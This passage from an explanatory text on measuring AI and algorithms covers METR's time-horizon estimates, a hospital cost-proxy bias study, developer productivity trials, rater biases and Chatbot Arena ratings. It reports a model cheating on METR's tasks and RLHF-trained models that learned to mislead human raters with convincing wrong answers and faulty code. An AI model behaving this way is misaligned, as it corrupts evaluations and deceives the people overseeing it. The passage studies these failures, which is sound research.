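where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and σ is the same S-shaped function that reward models use. The chance is one half when log₂ t = a/b, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b) hours. Because a/b is an exponent, a moderate change in the success rate can have a huge effect. With an invented b of 0.5, raising a from 2 to 3 increases the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks from 62% to 82%, but quadruples the time horizon from 16 hours to 64.

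Few long tasks are available to constrain the curve. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model had already solved some of the hardest tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, excluding attempts with cheating removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That makes sense for someone who wants to know how much work the model will do as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as success may credit the model with tasks it didn't solve. Excluding those attempts avoids both assumptions but makes the estimate extremely uncertain. The calculation is objective once METR has chosen a rule and labelled the attempts, but the choice of rule changes the result by a factor of more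 than 20.

Detecting cheating also takes judgement. METR faced a simpler case in its August 2025 study, when it excluded runs in which agents had found the human solution online. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may have influenced how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, so different instructions could have produced different scores even under the same rule.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, based on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication because the evaluation used confidential information. METR states that this review did not change its conclusions.

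## Medical costs used as a measure of medical need

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were hard to interpret because the model had exploited the tests. A measure can also fail when nobody exploits it. For example, US hospitals chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. Its predictions were accurate, but the Black patients it scored as high-risk were considerably sicker than White patients with the same scores.

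The extra care came from "high-risk care management" schemes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The schemes are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is difficult to predict because hospitals would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the scheme. They therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and try to predict need instead.

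An algorithm learns to predict from a label, an outcome recorded in past data. No database records need, but insurers record costs for everyone they cover. Cost is also a single number, so it puts a broken hip and kidney failure on the same scale without a clinician having to judge how ill anyone is. Sicker people generally receive more care, so cost and need are highly correlated. Cost was appealing partly because "health needs" is an ambiguous concept and hard to quantify, as *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) points out. Hospitals also had a financial reason to use cost, because their contracts with insurers made them bear some of the risk of high costs.

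### Illness at equal risk scores

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to this one's inputs, predictions and label for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply algorithms of this type to about 200 million people a year. SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, put the figure for this software at 70 million.

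The researchers used 2013 to 2015 records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured. The algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the scheme. It also asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

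If R is the score and Y is an outcome in the following year, the researchers count the algorithm as unbiased when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. They first took Y to be the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

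Blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which depend less on how a doctor codes a diagnosis, followed the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients', and their HbA1c, a blood measure of diabetes severity, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier studies, the researchers calculate that these differences correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

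Counting the patients of each race above the 97th percentile would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of this group, so the algorithm could even seem to favour them. But Black patients were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong quantity

The gap between Black and White patients with the same score almost disappeared when the outcome measured was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who tested the algorithm against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have concluded that it treated both groups alike.

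Both results are possible because Black patients received less care than equally sick White patients. Their care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less if the specific conditions were also the same. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Even with insurance, poorer patients may lack transport to a clinic or be unable to leave work. The researchers also point to discrimination and distrust of the health system. In a trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

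In an invented example, two patients have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Patient A lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly. Patient B works shifts, has no car and misses many appointments. The algorithm predicts next year's cost as $1,000 plus 0.9 times last year's, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000.

| | Chronic conditions | Cost last year | Predicted cost | Actual cost next year | Extra care |
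|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 4 | $12,000 | $11,800 | $11,800 | yes |
| Patient B | 4 | $7,000 | $7,300 | $7,300 | no |

The cost prediction is exactly right for both patients, but only one gets help. The cut-off is $10,000 in past costs, which a patient reaches with four conditions at A's rate of $3,000 per condition, but only with six at B's rate of $1,750. More generally, if a group's care costs k dollars per condition, a member whose care costs C dollars has C/k conditions, so at the same cost, members of the group with the lower k are sicker. A better learning method would not fix this, because it would only predict cost more accurately.

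Cost was therefore a reliable measure but not a valid one for this purpose. The fault was in the label before training began, whereas the summarisers in the earlier experiments got worse as developers optimised them harder against a score. It did not require any patient, doctor or hospital to manipulate anything. The industry's own tests could not reveal the fault, because the Society of Actuaries measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) describes bias from mismeasured proxies as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias.

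### Three alternative labels

To estimate how much the bias affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated removing it. They compared White patients above the 97th percentile with Black patients below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped when the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

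This simulation relied on hindsight, because it used the illnesses patients turned out to have in the year the algorithm was predicting. It shows how large the disparity was, but a real algorithm with a better label would not necessarily select the same people. The researchers therefore also trained three new algorithms on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same training method and left out race, but each had a different label:

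- total costs;
- avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays;
- the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

The table describes the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs and conditions in the test data.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
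|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was the best of the three at predicting its own label, so comparing their accuracy does not show which label to use. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that the three predict all the outcomes similarly well, while the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. But the group chosen by predicted illness had 41% more of the chronic conditions than the group chosen by predicted total cost. It accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs, so a hospital hoping to prevent emergencies would have lost little by switching to predicted illness.

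Doctors had the final say over most enrolments and could in principle have corrected for bias in the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands, at the same enrolment rates, would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their significance test (P = 0.83) gives little reason to think they corrected any. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as which practice a patient attended, so the figures don't isolate the doctors' judgement.

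### Measuring need

The number of chronic conditions tracks need more closely than cost does, but it gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. It also depends on access to care, because patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) notes that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can misclassify patients. If Black patients see doctors less often, more of their illnesses probably go unrecorded, in which case the true gap in health was wider than the recorded 4.8 to 3.8.

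*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) examines this problem for diabetes, which many people have without being diagnosed. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes. A model that let the threshold for diagnosis vary with health insurance predicted the risk better. However, diagnosis data alone can't determine those thresholds, so the correction needs outside information about who has undiagnosed diabetes.

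Using avoidable costs removes some of these faults but still measures spending, so a patient who stays at home during a crisis adds nothing to the total. Clinicians could rate need instead, but their ratings would be subjective, unlike the billing record. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* points out that even radiologists routinely disagree about what a scan shows, and a rating of overall need leaves more room for disagreement.

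The scheme can also change the label by changing what enrolled patients cost. In a reanalysis of data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that cost misclassified enrolled and unenrolled patients at quite different rates. Enrolled patients may cost more at the same level of illness because nurses supervise them more closely and arrange more care. Past costs also feed into the next score, so patients in the scheme could look needier than equally sick patients outside it. The reanalysis used chronic conditions as its standard of comparison but described that standard as imperfect too.

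Whether need is the right target depends on the purpose of the scheme. A hospital that only wanted to budget for next year would be right to predict total cost. If it wants to do the most good, it should look for patients whom the scheme can help, and extra appointments may not make much difference for some of the sickest. Obermeyer and colleagues accept the industry's assumption that patients with the greatest need benefit most, but don't test it. They cite evidence that these schemes mainly prevent acute crises and don't reduce costs overall, which weakens the case for using total cost as a label. Choosing among the other labels partly requires deciding whom the scheme is for, which can't be settled by collecting more data.

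### Responses and later research

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test probably favoured the new label, because it measured bias by illness and the index was partly a prediction of health. At the time of publication, the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a version for wider use.

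Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. The company responded that the study had confirmed the cost model to be "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but hospitals were using the predictions to find people who needed care. According to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database, the company also called the algorithm "just one of many data elements". The enrolment figures offer little support for this defence, because doctors had other information about their patients and still enrolled much the same mix as the scores alone would have produced.

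On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They wrote in their letter that state law prohibits insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes them as calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". On that reading, a developer who chose a biased label in good faith would still be responsible for its effects.

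*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) later found that models trained to predict high medical expenses from a nationally representative survey inherited the same bias. Simple statistical corrections reduced it considerably.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that when a proxy such as medical cost is the only label available, adding inputs can improve predictions of the proxy while worsening predictions of the real target, such as medical need. For a simple class of models, this always happens if, with the other inputs held fixed, the new input is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the target in the other.

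Suppose that living near a hospital leads people to use more care but doesn't affect their health. Of two patients who each cost $7,000 last year, the one living nearby was probably less ill, because it takes less illness to reach that cost when a hospital is close. Her address makes higher costs next year more likely but greater need less likely. An algorithm trained on cost would use the address to raise her score, so the developer should leave it out. In a 2023 preprint of the paper, the researchers tested this idea on the data from Obermeyer and colleagues. They trained simple and complex models on cost, then checked how well each identified patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. They conclude that leaving out some inputs can make such a tool both more accurate and more equitable. Similarly, in the diabetes study, adding information about insurance made an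 ordinary model trained on diagnoses worse.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested whether a measure called AEquity could identify which of the three labels compared by Obermeyer and colleagues was biased. It reports that AEquity did so with data from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A developer could therefore check candidate labels before collecting a full dataset, but someone would still have to propose a better label than cost.

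Some developers still test cost predictions mainly against cost. *Prediction of non-emergent acute care utilization and cost among patients receiving Medicaid* describes a later model for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. Its developers knew that unequal access to care could distort their data, and they compared the model's errors in predicting hospital and emergency visits across racial groups. For cost, they compared predicted and observed spending by race, a check that Impact Pro's predictions had passed at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

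## Developers' estimates and raters' mistakes

In the translation and coding cases, people's ratings exposed faults in automatic scores, but human judgement can also be the less accurate measure. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although their recorded working times showed that the tools had slowed them down.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to work on real issues.

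Each developer listed issues and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. On 136 issues the developers could use any AI tool or none, and on the other 110 they could not use generative AI. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise just because AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before the coin flip and then measuring how long it took.

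The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time without AI] − 1,

so a negative S means that AI saves time. They estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The table applies each forecast and estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 minutes |
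| Developers' forecast before the work | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The developers' estimate hardly changed after they did the work. Their later estimate is well outside the confidence interval, so the evidence that they overestimated AI's help is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down.

Without any adjustment, the average times differed by 34%. By chance, the issues in the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The researchers corrected for this with a regression of roughly the form

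log T = a + b·AI + c·log F,

where T is the time taken, F is the forecast time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage effect is e^b − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a b of about 0.17.

The measured result therefore still relies on the developers' judgement. They forecast how long tasks would take and reported their own working times, which the researchers could compare with screen recordings. Both are easier than estimating how much AI helped. The forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. A developer can time a task with a clock, but to estimate how much time AI saved, she has to compare the task with a version of it that she never did. Random assignment provides that comparison for the average task, though not for any single one.

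### Explanations and objections

The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to contribute. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. METR found that agents' code often needed repair even after passing tests, which it thinks helps explain the slowdown. The trial was too small to test these causes separately.

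Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but that group slowed down by a similar amount, and the researchers saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Other ways of calculating the effect gave similar results. It is harder to rule out that developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less likely to join. Becker and colleagues caution against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

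Time may also be the wrong measure. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that time is only one aspect of productivity and that no single metric is right. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may have done more work on each issue, although longer code is not necessarily better. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which would be a benefit in itself. It might also explain why the work felt quicker, though Rush said the study did not fully address why developers misjudged the effect. Even if AI improved other things, METR had asked the developers about time, and on average they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower.

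### METR's second experiment

METR began another trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why it failed to give a reliable answer. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

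The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Withheld tasks can greatly change the time saving that an experiment measures. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that would take two hours each without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on them. She also has two tasks that would take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts her work from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If she submitted only the eight short tasks, the experiment would measure a saving of 10%.

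METR (2026) therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. This assumes that AI really would have saved more time on the tasks developers held back. The first trial gives some reason to doubt this, because its developers' expectations about AI were wrong on average. Nobody can check how much time AI would have saved on tasks that never entered the experiment.

Even recording the time had become harder. Some developers started an agent on one issue and worked on something else while it ran, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task. Others didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

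Based on its conversations with developers, METR believes AI probably speeds them up more in early 2026 than it did in early 2025, but it considers the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis, assumed large gains where selection might have hidden them and arrived at a speed-up of about 20%. Its author presents this as a way to explore the selection problem, not as a best guess.

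METR considered several new designs, including paying more for shorter experiments and assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Assigning developers this way would stop them from choosing tasks based on whether they might have to do them without AI, but even more people might refuse to join. Another option is to give everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design from November. Participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

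Because everyone had an AI model and the same task, the pilot avoided the refusals and the choice of tasks. But it compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show how much faster either is than working without AI. It also covered only one task, with an easily measured goal, and the gain may differ for work whose quality is harder to measure.

### Estimates of productivity in 2026

Surveys give much larger figures than the trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people start doing tasks that AI makes quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but matters little to the project.

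Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the first trial and may have corrected, or overcorrected, their answers because of it.

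The highest estimates come from AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal polls, and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR also found that the company's models were improving faster, but this is a different quantity from staff productivity, so it neither confirms nor refutes the staff's estimate.

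Records of work avoid some of the problems with memory, but they measure other things. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had three AI models, instead of people, estimate how long an engineer would need to write each change to OpenAI's Codex program without AI. By these estimates, individual contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of their working days.

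More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an MIT and Wharton study of over 100,000 developers, in which agents that worked alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a likely reason in records from 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision, so part of the gain in writing code never reached the final product.

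AI tools from 2026 therefore probably do speed up developers' work, but estimates of how much depend heavily on the measure. None of the largest estimates comes from a randomised comparison with work done without AI.

### Raters who judge text

Raters who judge a finished text don't have to imagine how long it would have taken to write, but they may still look at the wrong features. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 online workers to judge whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a language model. Each worker read five passages, and half of all the passages were human-written. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the model was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time when it was the newer GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

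The raters also barely agreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was between 0 and 0.05 on the GPT-3 texts. Yet they marked about half of their answers as "definitely" human or machine. Their explanations mentioned spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as content, and different raters cited the same feature as evidence for opposite conclusions.

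The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people. The most effective gave people three practice texts and explained the answers, but it raised accuracy only to 55%, and the improvement was not significant when stories, news and recipes were analyzed separately. Raters who can't identify the author may still be able to judge quality, because a machine's recipe may be as good as a person's. But raters who focus mainly on grammar are poorly equipped to evaluate models that rarely make grammatical mistakes.

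In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested a more specific bias. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either confidently or cautiously. One group of online workers marked errors in the answers, another rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

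The workers missed many factual errors, especially in confident answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, though this alone doesn't show which caused the other. The researchers marked each output's errors using the most common answer from several workers, but this did not remove the bias.

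In a separate test, the workers rated answers to the wrong question. They correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also marked them as having more factual errors, even though whether a statement is true doesn't depend on the question. They seem to have formed a general impression of each answer and let it affect their judgement of specific errors. Factual errors also lowered overall quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

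The study's main weakness is that it used the researchers' own labels as the standard. They knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also found that Llama 2, a model trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

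### Answers trained for approval

If raters miss certain errors, training models on their approval can make those errors more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers to compare models before and after such training. In the first, models answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. Raters saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its supporting argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, models wrote programs for problems from the APPS dataset. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it.

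The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and ten students with Python experience for the programs. They paid more for correct judgements and did not reveal which model had produced an output. For the questions, they trained models against two reward models, one trained on ratings of similar arguments and the other on public votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers imitated the raters by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

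| | Questions, ratings of arguments | Questions, public votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

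After training, the models gave hardly any more correct answers, but raters approved of their answers more often. In the first column, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. They were still making an effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterward.

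The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on running tests, and the programs often passed all the tests raters wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's, but the raters' tests found errors only in the original model's program. Training reinforced whatever earned the reward, so this behavior could have arisen without any intention to deceive.

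When the researchers rewarded correct answers directly, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This supports the claim that the flawed reward caused the problem.

The time limit was too short for the raters to read most passages in full. A typical passage had about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or some 3,800 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The results therefore don't show that careful readers would make as many mistakes. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and are now old, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. The programming result is also partly a case of gaming a weak automatic metric, because the reward depended on two easy tests and not on direct human approval.

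### Noise, shared bias and inability to check

These studies show three faults in human judgement, and each needs a different remedy. The first is noise, which is random variation between judgements. The second is shared bias, which pushes most raters in the same direction. The third is that raters lack the time, knowledge or tools to check whether an output is right.

Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus a shared bias b and an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of the average of n scores is then

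b² + σ²/n.

With a σ of 1 point and a bias of 0.5, a single rater is typically off by about 1.1 points. Averaging 25 raters reduces this to 0.54, but more raters cannot reduce it below 0.5. Adding raters therefore works well for noisy ratings, such as those for Japanese in the 2025 translation competition.

When raters share a bias, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater. The table starts from how often raters accepted a wrong answer in the first column of Wen and colleagues' results. It assumes, unrealistically, that raters judge independently and that every wrong answer is equally convincing.

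| | One rater | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 27% | 3% |
| If raters guessed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After training | 65% | 85% | over 99% |

Before training, extra raters would catch more of the wrong answers. After training, they would approve more of them.

Experts can reduce a bias that other raters share if they don't have it themselves. Professional translators, for example, ranked the 2020 translation systems differently from less expert raters. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators could reduce the influence of general impressions on judgements of specific errors. But expertise in a subject is not enough. In METR's first trial, the economists' and machine-learning researchers' forecasts were further from the measured result than the developers' estimates were. The two groups'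 average forecasts differed by only one percentage point, so asking more of these experts would probably have produced the same wrong answer with greater confidence.

More time and better tools can help people who can't check an output. The correct answers in QuALITY came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so people could judge these questions much better than the three-minute raters did. Tools only help if people use them on the part that is wrong. The programming raters could run the code, but their three to five tests missed faults that the dataset's average of 34 tests per problem could catch. Researchers have proposed using language models to write more tests or point out errors for raters, but according to Wen and colleagues, most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

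Developers who estimate how much time AI saved them have a different problem. Even with more time or a better tool, they can't observe how long the same task would have taken without AI. METR could estimate the average time saved by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI, but this method became unreliable once developers started avoiding tasks they might have to do without AI.

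## Chatbot rankings built from public votes

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots, lets anyone vote, whereas Wen and colleagues hired their raters and gave them instructions. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego opened the site in April 2023 as part of a research group called LMSYS. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A statistical model turns the votes into a rating for each chatbot. Developers try to raise these ratings, and companies quote them in their announcements.

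### From votes to ratings

A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they are tied, or both are bad. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of these votes, the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so visitors can't judge a model by its reputation.

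Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons instead of scores because so many different people would struggle to apply one grading scale consistently. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on 50 models.

Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. The site therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each chatbot a rating R, such that

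P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A leads B by 100 points, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) of the votes, or about 64%. With a 10-point lead, A should win only 51.4%, and with a 400-point lead, its odds of winning are 10 to 1. Reward models use the same S-shaped curve in different units, and one point on a reward model's scale equals about 174 points here.

A program looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64% of their votes, B beats C in 64%, and A beats C in 70%, with equally many votes for each pair. The first two results each correspond to a gap of 100 points, but with a 200-point gap, A would beat C 76% of the time. The best fit puts neighbouring chatbots 83 points apart and predicts 62%, 62% and 72%. No set of ratings can reproduce all three results, because the method uses a single number to describe how much people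 like each chatbot.

Only the differences between chatbots' ratings matter, so the ratings might not change if every chatbot became twice as helpful overnight. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which analyses Arena's votes, counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out votes for "both are bad". A visitor who reports getting two useless answers therefore has no effect on the resulting ranking.

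### What voters reward

Visitors to the site ask whatever they like and keep asking new questions, including ones with no single right answer, which fixed tests usually leave out. Chiang and colleagues report that the votes agreed well with the judgements of expert raters. But conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes followed a single exchange and provide little evidence about longer work. The questions also depend on who visits, and one released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

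Voters respond to presentation as well as content. In August 2024 LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tried to separate the two with a method called style control. It adds four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The chance that A wins becomes

σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄),

where each β is a chatbot's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. The program estimates the strengths and the effects together. For length, the difference is

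(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B),

which LMSYS then normalises. Dividing by the sum means that 40 words against 20 counts as a big difference (0.33), while 520 against 500 hardly counts (0.02).

Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If normalising means measuring in standard deviations, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes when the models are otherwise equal, an advantage of about 43 rating points.

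The ranking changed considerably when LMSYS removed these effects. In the table, models can share a place. "Hard prompts" are a more difficult subset of the questions.

| Model | All prompts | All, style controlled | Hard prompts | Hard, style controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
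| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

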